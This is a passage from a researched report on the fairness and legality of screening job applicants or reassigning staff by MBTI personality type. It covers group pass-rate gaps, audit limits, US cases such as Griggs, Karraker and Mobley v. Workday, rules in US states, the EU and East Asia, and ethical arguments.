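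Evidence on age is thinner. Cummings (1995), in *Age Group Differences and Estimated Frequencies of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Preferences*, found significant differences between age groups on all four pairs. In OPP's much larger sample, introverts were only 1.4 years older than extraverts on average, and the other pairs differed by about a year or less. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* found that older people tended to be more agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic and less open. Three-quarters of the 773 people who took the longer questionnaire were 30 or younger, so the study is weak evidence about applicants in their fifties. If the trend holds, a rule that requires openness would favor younger applicants.

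### Autistic and other disabled applicants

The best available figures come from a survey by the MBTI's publisher of people who knew their type (Hackston, 2024, *Research into MBTI type, neurodivergence, and neurodiversity*). Of the 73 respondents with an autism diagnosis, 82 percent were introverts, compared with 50 percent of those who were sure they were not autistic. A rule that keeps only extraverts would pass 18 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.36.

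The first group is small, so its true share of extraverts could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 28 percent, but even 28 percent gives a ratio below 0.6. A bigger concern is that the respondents may not represent job applicants well. Hackston recruited some of them through autism forums, and people reported their own diagnoses.

Eight percent of the introverts had an autism diagnosis, so most of the people an extraverts-only rule rejects are not autistic. Not every type rule works against autistic people. ISTJs had the highest rate of diagnosis, at 11 percent, so a firm that wanted ISTJs for its accounts department might hire more autistic people than one that ignored type.

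Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was associated mostly with perceiving and intuition, and INFPs were the most likely to have that diagnosis. The J filter that rejected the bookkeeper would reject people with ADHD more often than others. ESTJs, the "executive" type that one Chinese applicant routinely imitated, were the least likely to have any of the diagnoses in the survey.

A rejected applicant's potential contribution is harder to measure. Autistic respondents rated themselves about 0.7 standard deviations higher than non-autistic respondents did on noticing details that others miss. This skill would be useful in bookkeeping, but self-ratings are weak evidence of skill.

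There appears to be no similar count for applicants with depression or physical disabilities. The MBTI has no neuroticism scale, so its letters probably separate people with depression from others less sharply than a Big Five score for emotional stability would. A rule that selects extraverts could still reject people with depression somewhat more often than others, since introversion correlates with neuroticism at 0.27.

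### Translated questionnaires

A multinational firm may apply one rule to staff who answered in different languages. In OPP's samples of managers and professionals, 66 percent of those who took the Swedish version were thinking types, compared with 92 percent for the Spanish version. A rule that selects thinking types would pass the Swedish group at 0.72 times the rate of the Spanish group. A rule that selects feeling types would pass 34 percent of the Swedish group and 8 percent of the Spanish group, a ratio of 0.24.

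Spanish managers may really prefer to decide by logic, or the wording of the Spanish questions may make the T answers sound better. The firms that used the questionnaire in each country may also have tested different kinds of staff. The percentages don't show which explanation is right.

Other results suggest that the language versions differ in accuracy. After people received feedback, OPP asked them which type fitted them best and compared their answers with their questionnaire results. All four letters matched for 72 percent of people in the Dutch studies and 48 percent in the Polish one. The S–N scale's internal consistency was 0.82 in Danish and 0.71 in Russian.

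The consistency of the S–N scale varies by region even when everyone takes the test in English. Schaubhut and colleagues reported that, for the North American English version of Form M, it was 0.88 in Australia and New Zealand, but 0.81 in Latin America and in the Middle East and North Africa. Many people in the last two regions were presumably reading a second language.

### Three complaints people call bias

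A woman whom the T rule rejects could object to it on three different grounds, and each needs its own evidence:

- Unequal selection rates: the rule passes fewer women than men. Counting applicants is enough to show this.
- Unequal meaning: a man and a woman who make decisions in the same way get different letters, because the questions work differently for them. Showing this requires an independent measure of how people decide, or a check on whether men and women with the same overall score answer particular questions differently.
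- Unequal prediction: the letter says something about how well men will work but little or nothing about women. Showing this requires performance records for both.

The American figures show unequal selection rates. Evidence on whether scores mean the same thing across groups is scarce, and vendors sometimes offer reliability figures instead. Schaubhut and colleagues found similar internal consistency across ethnic groups, and OPP reports the same for men and women. But internal consistency wouldn't change if badly worded questions added three points toward F to every woman's score, because the differences between women's scores would stay the same. Many women near the middle would still get a different letter.

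Some evidence suggests that workplaces influence the answers. During the development of OPP's questionnaire, 386 trained MBTI users said whether they had felt pressure to report one side of a pair. Of those who had felt pressure on thinking–feeling, 63 percent felt it toward thinking, and most attributed it to the nature of their work or their organization's norms. If men and women face different expectations, men and women with the same inclination could get different letters, but these studies did not test that.

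There is almost no evidence on whether type labels predict work outcomes equally well for different groups, because so few studies test whether they predict them at all. In the air traffic controller study, 87 percent of the trainees were men, so its near-zero correlations are based mostly on men.

A test can also select men and women at equal rates but predict performance only for men. Suppose a conscientiousness score correlates at 0.2 with performance among men and at 0 among women, and both sexes have the same average score. An employer who hires the better-scoring half gets an impact ratio of 1. About 56% of the men hired perform above the median, compared with 50% of the women, so the test screened out women no more accurately than random selection would have.

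### What an impact-ratio audit can detect

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without access to the program's code. If enough people applied, this method would detect a T filter or a model that had learned to favor T.

An audit of selection-rate ratios does not measure whether a hiring rule is valid. Software that assigned J or P by tossing a coin and rejected every P would pass about 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The ratio of their selection rates would almost certainly be well above 0.80, so the software would pass the audit even though its label has a validity of 0 and it turns away about half of all good applicants.

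The same random label often fails the four-fifths rule in small samples. With 20 men and 20 women, the ratio falls below 0.80 by chance in about 46% of audits, and with 100 of each, it does so in about 11%. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often signaled adverse impact between groups that did not differ.

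Pooling jobs can hide large gaps between men and women. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for accounting posts, where the software keeps only T types, and another 1,000 of each apply for customer care, where it keeps only F types. At the American rates, 676 men and 383 women pass the accounting filter, and 324 men and 617 women pass the customer care filter. Across the firm, 1,000 men and 1,000 women get through, a ratio of 1.00. But the software favors men for accounting, where women pass at 0.57 times the men's rate, and women for customer care, where men pass at 0.53 times the women's rate.

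An audit also covers only the groups it counts, so an extravert rule with a ratio of 0.36 for autistic applicants could pass. Employers seldom know which applicants are autistic, and many applicants would rather not tell them. The audit also misses people who never applied, such as introverts deterred by a café's advertisement for extraverts.

Developers who know the target can also tune a model to meet it. The firm with the T rule could reach 0.80 by letting in 158 feeling-type women at random, without making the rule any better at choosing staff. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, suggest that people who build and audit models should use a combination of fairness measures, because they have more information at that stage than a single ratio uses.

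### Scoring men and women separately

An employer could remove the sex gap by comparing women only with other women and men only with other men, which is called within-group norming. On the T–F scale, this would lower the women's cut-off by about 0.75 standard deviations. Then 676 of every 1,000 women would pass, the same rate as men.

Whether separate norms for men and women are fair depends on why their scores differ. If the questions push women toward feeling, separate norms correct a measurement error. If women do rely less on detached logic, the norms label some women thinking types for answers that would make a man a feeling type. The older Form G had some of this problem because it scored thinking and feeling differently by sex, and it still labeled 69 percent of men and 39 percent of women as thinking types.

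Separate norms may also lower average performance. The women who pass would score 0.75 standard deviations lower on average than the men who pass. If the scale correlated 0.2 with performance for both sexes, the women's expected performance would be 0.15 standard deviations lower. But there is no sign that the T–F scale predicts performance nearly that well. Judged by its overlap with agreeableness (0.42) and the validity of agreeableness (0.10), its correlation with performance would be about 0.04, in favor of feeling types. The controller study found a slight link in the other direction, between T and promotion. Because the scale predicts performance so weakly, separate norms would lower expected performance very little, but so would dropping the T rule, which would also treat everyone alike.

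Separate norms also have practical limits. The employer must know each applicant's sex, decide what to do about people who don't state it, and then do the same for ethnicity, age and language, where the groups overlap. US law has barred employers from adjusting test scores by sex or race since 1991. A firm that recorded only the four-letter types can't move the cut-off, because it has no scores.

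## Laws, lawsuits and enforcement records

The law usually allows employers to treat people differently because of their personality. Anti-discrimination laws protect specific characteristics, such as race, sex, age, religion and disability, and almost never include personality type. A job applicant could therefore lose in an American court even if she proved that a program rejected her for being an INFP.

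She would have a better case if the rule also did something the law forbids. That can happen in four main ways:

- Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact: a rule that looks neutral turns away far more members of a protected group, and the employer cannot justify it.
- Disability law: the test amounts to a medical examination, or the rule screens out people because of a disability.
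- Privacy and data protection: the employer had no right to collect the type, or collected it for one purpose and used it for another.
- Rules on automated decisions: the software decided without the notice, audit or human review that the law requires.

An employer who chose a personality-type rule to keep women out would also be liable for intentional discrimination, but a plaintiff would have to prove that motive.

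### Griggs and the law of disparate impact

The American law of disparate impact began with a dispute over tests for transfers between departments. At Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina, Black employees had worked only in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On July 2, 1965, the day the job-discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began requiring new hires in the better departments to pass two general aptitude tests as well as have a high school diploma. It soon let existing staff without a diploma transfer if they passed the same tests. The pass marks were about the national median for high school graduates, so roughly half of graduates would have failed.

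Thirteen Black employees sued, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled for them unanimously. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held that intent was not needed, because the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company had never studied whether the tests predicted job performance. A vice president had testified that they would improve the workforce in general, but white employees hired before the requirements took effect were doing well without having met them.

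Like Duke Power, the manager who wants bookkeepers typed as J has little evidence beyond his belief that the rule picks better staff. His rule is legally safer only because men and women are typed as J at similar rates.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a gap in selection rates between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A rule that admits only thinking types would probably fail because it passes far fewer women than men, there is almost no research evidence that it is job-related, and structured interviews are an obvious alternative.

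Four federal agencies set out how they would judge such proof in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The four-fifths benchmark comes from the Guidelines and is a rule of thumb for enforcement. Courts also look at statistical significance. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant, and a larger one may not if few people applied.

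Two lesser-known provisions of the Guidelines matter more for type labels. One bars employers from relying on a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional literature or how widely other firms use it in place of evidence of validity. The other bars them from defending tests of traits such as personality on the basis of content validity, the argument that a test is valid because it samples the job itself, as a typing test does for a typist. An employer therefore can't defend a J rule by pointing out that the description of J types sounds like bookkeeping. It needs data linking scores to performance, or research showing that the trait matters in that job.

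### The federal position since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority the law allows. In September the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which would remove the written benchmark.

None of this changes the 1991 statute or *Griggs*. Only Congress can repeal the statute, and a rejected applicant can still sue. She must first file a charge with the EEOC and get a notice of her right to sue, and she then has to pursue the case without the agency's investigators. That is a serious loss in a dispute about software, because the employer holds the records that would show a gap. The agency's priorities also don't bind state agencies or state courts.

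Defenders of the change argue that the doctrine pushes employers to hire to meet numerical targets, since a firm can avoid lawsuits by making its selection rates match across groups. But a firm can also avoid them by dropping a rule that does not work, which is what the business-necessity test is meant to achieve.

### Karraker and the test that was a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from giving medical examinations before a job offer, and a personality test can count as one. The leading case concerned Rent-A-Center, where three brothers, Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker, worked and wanted promotion. The company required nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire psychologists use in diagnosing mental illness. One item was "I commonly hear voices without knowing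 where they are coming from." The company scored the tests together and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" for promotion.

The trial court sided with Rent-A-Center because no psychologist had interpreted the MMPI answers and the scoring method was meant for employment. In *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center*, a federal appeals court reversed that part of the decision (Evans, 2005). The company claimed that it was measuring only ordinary moods, such as a fan's sadness after a team loses. Judge Evans asked why any firm would refuse to promote people for feeling sad on the wrong day. He thought the MMPI was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and that an employee with a paranoid disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale, however the company used the result.

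According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center Inc*, the trial court ordered the company in August 2005 to remove every test score from its Illinois facilities and stop using the results. The brothers' money award was small, with one plaintiff receiving $5,000. The trial court at first refused to award lawyers' fees, and the plaintiffs recovered $155,328.85 in fees and costs only after the appeals court reversed it again. Even when a challenge to a test can benefit all the staff, an individual employee may struggle to afford it.

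The ruling's reach is uncertain. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), published in MTTLR, a University of Michigan law review, describes a split with another federal appeals court over using the MMPI before a job offer. The parties in *Karraker* had also agreed to treat the tests as "pre-employment", although the brothers already worked at Rent-A-Center. The ADA is looser for existing staff, whom an employer may examine if the examination is job-related and necessary for the business, but Rent-A-Center never argued that its tests met this standard.

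The MBTI would probably not count as a medical examination. The EEOC guidance that the court relied on exempts tests of "honesty, preferences, and habits", and the MBTI's publisher describes its letters as preferences. The questionnaire also contains no questions about symptoms. A Big Five scale for emotional stability is more likely to count as a medical examination. Software that guesses from someone's writing whether they are depressed is more likely still, since its purpose would be to detect an impairment.

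A test that isn't medical can still violate the ADA, which separately forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, people with disabilities unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. This provision fits hiring rules based on personality type better than *Karraker* does. For example, a filter that accepts only extraverts would probably reject autistic applicants much more often than others. A rejected autistic applicant would not need a court to find that the MBTI is a medical test, or statistics from hundreds of applicants, if he could show that the rule excluded him because of his disability.

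### Complaints over retail personality tests

The best-known complaints under the ADA's screening provision concern questionnaires that large retailers gave to applicants for hourly jobs. In 2007 Vicky Sandy, who is hearing- and speech-impaired, applied to be a cashier, bagger and stocker at a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia. She scored 40 percent on a 50-question customer-service assessment. *Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection* (Ellin, 2012) says the report on her result suggested that the interviewer listen for "correct language" and "clear enunciation". Kroger rejected her and acknowledged in court documents that the score was part of the reason. She complained to the EEOC.

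Kyle Behm's complaints are better known. He was an engineering student in Georgia who applied for hourly jobs at Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreens and Yum Brands in 2012, about 18 months after he was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. All seven turned him down, although he had done similar work before. Weber and Dwoskin write in *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, a Wall Street Journal report, that a Kroger employee told him he had scored "red", a sign that he might ignore customers when upset. The Kroger test asked how much he agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful". He said he could have lied but didn't think that was ethical.

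Kyle's father, Roland, a lawyer, filed charges with the EEOC. According to the report, most of the companies denied fault but suggested they could find Kyle a job if he agreed not to take legal action. The family refused because it wanted the companies to change their hiring practices. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* notes that Roland's LinkedIn profile also listed him as a principal in a group that challenges pre-employment personality tests.

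The EEOC added the Kroger and PetSmart complaints to an investigation it had begun after Sandy's complaint and reviewed the other five separately. No court ruled on whether the tests had discriminated against Behm, but some practices changed. A 2012 version of Kroger's test had about 80 personality questions, and a later one had 12, along with questions about how applicants behave at work. Lowe's announced in December 2017 that it had changed its online screening to more readily consider people with mental health disabilities, according to the Bazelon Center, a disability-rights law group that worked with the company. The center's notice does not link the change to Behm's charge.

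Other retailers settled over different groups:

| Employer | What the agency found or alleged | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| CVS, Rhode Island | In 2011, state regulators found "probable cause" that its test illegally drew out information about mental health | CVS removed the questions and settled with the state's American Civil Liberties Union, without admitting or denying wrongdoing |
| Target | The EEOC found that hiring assessments had an adverse impact | $2.8 million settlement in 2015, no lawsuit |
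| Best Buy | The EEOC found it probable that personality tests used from 2003 to 2010 had an adverse impact by race and national origin | Agreement in 2018, no lawsuit, no admission of liability |
| CVS, nationwide | The EEOC made the same finding for 2002 to 2010 | Agreement with the EEOC |

According to Fortune (2015), Target said the settlement covered several thousand of the tens of millions of people who had applied over a decade, and that the EEOC had found no disparities in its actual hiring. A company's hiring can show no disparities even when a test has an adverse impact, because later stages can offset the earlier gap, but this doesn't help the applicants the test screened out.

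The EEOC (2018) announced that Best Buy had stopped using the tests after receiving the charge and would report on its hiring for several years. According to the EEOC release on CVS, the charges against that company also came from a former commissioner of the agency rather than a rejected applicant. An applicant sees only her own rejection, so she cannot compare pass rates by race, but an agency can if it obtains the records. Obtaining records can require litigation, as when Kronos, which administered the Kroger test, opposed the EEOC in court to avoid handing over its validity studies.

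Nearly all of these disputes ended without a judgment, so they show what someone challenged and what a company gave up to end the challenge, but they don't establish that a test was unlawful. None of them concerned a four-letter type. They are also a poor guide to how often tests do harm. Ellin reports that the EEOC received 164 charges about employment tests of any kind in the year to September 2012, out of about 100,000 charges. In a 2011 poll by an association of human resources staff, 18 percent of 495 respondents used personality tests in hiring or promotion. The low number of charges could mean that testing rarely hurts anyone, or that most rejected applicants never learn that a test was the reason.

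### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on hiring software is still undecided after almost four years. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. Several of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test. Mobley alleges that these tests are likely to reveal mental health disorders, and that people with depression and anxiety do worse on them.

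Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only sells software. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) rejected that argument for most of the federal claims. Federal law covers an employer's "agents", and Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. She saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a person doing the same task. However, she found that Workday was not an "employment agency", because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

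Judge Lin gave an example to show why vendors need to be liable. If a vendor secretly built a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, the employer would not have discriminated on purpose, because it didn't know. Without agent liability, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

Judge Lin distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". If a manager sets a program to keep only J applicants, the program is applying the employer's rule, and the employer is the obvious defendant. If a vendor's model learns to score J types higher and recommends candidates on that basis, the vendor may be liable too. She was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, taken as true, were enough for the case to continue.

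In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, allowed Workday to ask her to split up the group after more evidence came in. Mobley had to meet only a low standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

In 2026 the parties have disputed which claims can proceed and who can bring them. HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rewrote their complaint in March after an order from Judge Lin. They argued that California law applies because Workday designs and controls its tools there, and alleged that the tools pick up signs of physical disability, such as gaps in employment and medical leave. On June 22 Judge Lin refused to dismiss the California claims but granted another part of Workday's motion, according to Maatman,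 Brown and Underwood (2026) of the law firm Duane Morris. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring such claims, so a higher court may still overturn her ruling.

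More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On November 10, 2026, the company asked the judge to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it says would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's main arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

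That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. The same outcomes would appear even if the software were biased. A useful test would check whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 than at the others, but the missing ages make that hard for either side to show. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

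The three disputed features named in Workday's brief compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match an opening, and show recruiters past applicants. None is a personality test, so the case may end without a ruling on the tests Mobley described.

### State and city rules

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using some automated tools to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. A poor impact ratio does not itself violate the law, although the published figure could help someone suing under other laws.

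The definition covers only tools based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and under the city's regulations the output must essentially decide the matter or outweigh every other factor. A manager's fixed filter for J types might fall outside it, and so might a model whose recommendation a recruiter can ignore. The audits also don't cover disability, age or validity.

Compliance has been poor or hard to verify. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool the law covers, but employers decide that for themselves and outsiders cannot check. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day and cites a critical audit by the state comptroller in December 2025.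 City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years, but that is less reassuring because its hotline misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about the law.

Illinois and California have gone further than New York by making discriminatory results unlawful instead of only requiring a report. An Illinois amendment in force since January 1, 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. It also requires employers to tell people that they are using AI for these purposes, and bans using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Weber and Dwoskin report that, years earlier, Xerox voluntarily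 stopped considering applicants' commuting time, which predicted who would stay in the job, because the data could count against people from minority neighborhoods.

California's employment rules, in force since October 1, 2025, come closest to mentioning type labels. They define automated decision systems to include computer-based tests that measure an applicant's or employee's personality, attitude or "cultural fit". Employers must keep the data for four years, and a court can weigh whether they tested for bias. Rules from California's privacy agency apply from January 1, 2027 to large businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in important decisions. These rules cover hiring and the assignment of work, and they require advance notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

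Colorado's law is less settled. As passed in 2024, it required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems, including those used in employment. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and the governor who signed it pressed for a narrower version. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. Summaries of the 2024 law may be out of date, so employers there should check the current text. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim.

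| Place | What the rule does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Requires published bias audits for hiring and promotion tools | In force, weakly enforced |
| Illinois | Forbids discriminatory effects from AI and requires notice | In force |
| California, employment rules | Apply discrimination law to automated systems, including personality tests | In force |
| California, privacy rules | Require notice and opt-outs for important automated decisions | Compliance due January 1, 2027 |
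| Colorado | Required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Postponed and under challenge |
| Connecticut | Bars AI as a defense to discrimination claims | In force |

### Europe

European Union law also forbids indirect discrimination but has no four-fifths benchmark. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one sex, ethnic origin, age, religion, sexual orientation or disability status at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An employer would have difficulty showing that a personality-type rule is appropriate without evidence to support it.

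Courts have applied this idea to a test and to a scheduling algorithm. In Britain, whose law has the same root, Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to the Government Legal Service and asked to write short answers in its multiple-choice test of judgment. The service refused, and she narrowly failed. In 2017 an appeal tribunal upheld her claim of indirect discrimination. In Italy, a Bologna court ruled against the delivery firm Deliveroo in December 2020. Its software had given riders lower priority in booking shifts if they cancelled late, whatever the reason, which penalized strikers. The firm had to pay €50,000 to the unions that sued. Neither case involved a personality type, but the Bologna ruling shows that an algorithm that allocates work can break discrimination law even if it never rejects anyone.

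Data-protection law applies even when no protected group is harmed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for storing someone's type, must keep it accurate, and may not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. That is a serious obstacle to a program that staffs teams using types from an old workshop. Consent would rarely solve the problem, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

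The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions when a contract requires the automated decision, a specific law allows it or the person explicitly consents, and the person can usually still demand human review. Courts have looked at what the human reviewer actually does, so having a manager click "approve" may not be enough to avoid the limit. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human review of some of Uber's decisions to shut out drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's personality-fit score could count if recruiters nearly always follow it.

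The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, or allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The last category seems to cover programs that staff teams by personality type. Employers using a high-risk system would have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs, check that the data they enter are relevant, and inform workers and their representatives before they start using it.

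A fixed rule, such as a filter that requires a J type, probably falls outside the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of AI requires a system that infers how to produce its output, and it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would cover a model that learns to favor J types, and the GDPR covers both the model and the filter.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for employment systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed that date in spring 2026. An employer planning a system should therefore work toward December 2027, after checking the amended text. The Act's ban on software that infers emotions at work has applied since February 2,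 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

### South Korea, China and Taiwan

A South Korean employer that asks applicants for their personality type probably doesn't break the country's main hiring statute, the Fair Hiring Procedure Act. The Act bars firms with 30 or more employees from asking for certain details unrelated to the job, including height, weight, birthplace, marital status and parents' occupations, but personality type isn't on the list. The café that barred ENTJs was too small for the Act to cover, and it probably wouldn't have broken the Act even if it had been larger.

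Since March 2024, people in South Korea have been able to demand an explanation of a fully automated decision about them, and to refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights. A separate Korean AI law, in force since January 22, 2026, classes AI used to judge job applicants as "high-impact" and requires risk management and human oversight for it.

Chinese law leaves more room for argument because its lists of protected groups and traits are open-ended in practice. The Employment Promotion Law names ethnicity, race, sex and religion, and also protects disabled people, rural workers and carriers of infectious diseases. In 2019, for example, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for Yan Jialin, whom a resort company had rejected with the note "Henan person", a reference to her home province. The court awarded her 10,000 yuan, and the Supreme People's Court later made the case a guide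 for other courts. The test was whether the employer had relied on something people are born into, such as sex or place of origin, that has no inherent link to the job.

An applicant such as Bai Shu, who said a bank had rejected her for being an ENTJ, could argue that personality is also largely unchosen and that the bank never linked it to the work. The bank would answer that temperament affects work and that interviewers judge it all the time. The guiding case does not settle this dispute, which underlies the lawyers' claims that rejecting people on a test result alone may be unlawful. Applicants may have a better argument under China's personal information law, which requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and lets people refuse decisions made solely by software that have a major effect on them.

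Taiwan has the strictest rules of the three. Its Employment Service Act forbids discrimination by star sign and blood type, which lawmakers added in 2018 to a list that already covered appearance and age. Personality type is not on the list, but the Act also bars employers from demanding private information that the job does not require, and its implementing rules give psychological tests as an example. An employer that made applicants state an MBTI type would therefore have to show that the job required it. Whether a free online quiz counts as a psychological test is debatable, but an employer that called the quiz unscientific would struggle to explain why the job needed the result. The fine for demanding private information that the job does not require is NT$60,000 to NT$300,000, compared with NT$300,000 to NT$1.5 million for discrimination on a listed ground.

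### A program that reassigns staff by type

Suppose a consulting firm with offices in several countries asks staff for their MBTI types at a workshop. A year later, it enters them into a program that learns from past projects and recommends whom to move off client teams with "too many introverts". Managers almost always accept the recommendations. They move an autistic analyst listed as INFP, whose pay stays the same but who loses the client contact that leads to promotion at this firm.

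In the United States, he has no legal claim based on introversion itself. A sex-discrimination claim would also be weak, because men and women are introverts at almost the same rate. His best federal claim is under the ADA, since the rule tends to screen out autistic people and the firm would have to show that it is necessary for the work. He could also ask the firm to exempt him as a reasonable accommodation. The firm might be liable even though he kept his pay. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about intentional bias, the Supreme Court held that a worker challenging a transfer must show some harm to the terms of the job, but the harm need not be significant. The Uniform Guidelines, which may not stay in force, treat a transfer as an employment decision if it leads to a decision such as promotion.

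If the firm changed its rule to let only thinking types lead client teams, the women on its staff would have a strong disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the law Duke Power's workers used to challenge the tests they had to pass to transfer out of the labor department.

The laws that apply would also depend on where he works. New York City's audit law covers hiring and promotion, so it probably wouldn't cover a sideways move. Illinois law covers the terms of employment, and the firm should have told him it was using AI. California's employment rules would apply now, and its privacy rules would apply from January 2027 if managers' approval is only a formality.

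In Germany, using the types to staff teams would probably break the GDPR's limit on reusing personal data, because the firm collected them for a workshop. Before the firm moved anyone, the works council, the elected body that represents staff, would also have to agree to any guidelines for selecting people for transfer, including guidelines that an AI system draws up. If the managers approved every recommendation without checking it, the analyst could argue that the software decided alone and demand a real review. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the firm would also need proper human oversight and logs. In Taiwan, the analyst could complain that the firm had demanded a psychological test result that his job did not require.

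The vendor might be liable as well. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, a vendor whose model chooses whom to move looks more like the employer's agent than one whose program enforces the firm's cap of two introverts. The firm would be responsible for the result either way. It could avoid most of these claims by deleting the types from the program and choosing client teams by skill and past work, although a model still trained on projects staffed under the old rule could keep moving the same people.

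## Ethical arguments: would sorting by personality be fair if it worked?

An employer can obey the law and still treat people unfairly. The simplest objection to type rules is that they barely work, but that objection would weaken if better evidence showed that they did. Suppose the manager's rule works slightly, so that 54 of every 100 applicants with a J would be above-median bookkeepers, compared with 46 of every 100 with a P. Would it then be fair to turn the INFP applicant away because of her P?

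Many people would say that sorting by personality would be fair if it worked, because employers may choose the staff they want. *Screening Out Neurodiversity* sets this freedom against the protection of autistic and other neurodivergent people. Hiring on personality type usually does little harm to other vulnerable groups, since personality has no essential connection with race, gender or physical disability. But some objections to type rules don't depend on the applicant belonging to a vulnerable group.

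### Is rejecting introverts like rejecting women?

Some philosophers argue that hiring for extraversion is wrong for the same reason as hiring by race or sex:

1. It is wrong to hire on grounds that are irrelevant to the job (the Relevance Principle).
2. It is wrong to hire on features that people cannot control (the Fairness Principle).
3. Hiring by race or sex is generally wrong because it violates both principles.
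4. In a significant number of jobs, extraversion is almost irrelevant, and people have little control over how extraverted they are.
5. Hiring for extraversion in those jobs is therefore wrong too.

A label that slightly predicts performance is not strictly irrelevant. Those who still consider sorting by such a label unfair answer that most people would object to hiring by race even if white workers performed slightly better on average. The argument then depends mainly on the Fairness Principle.

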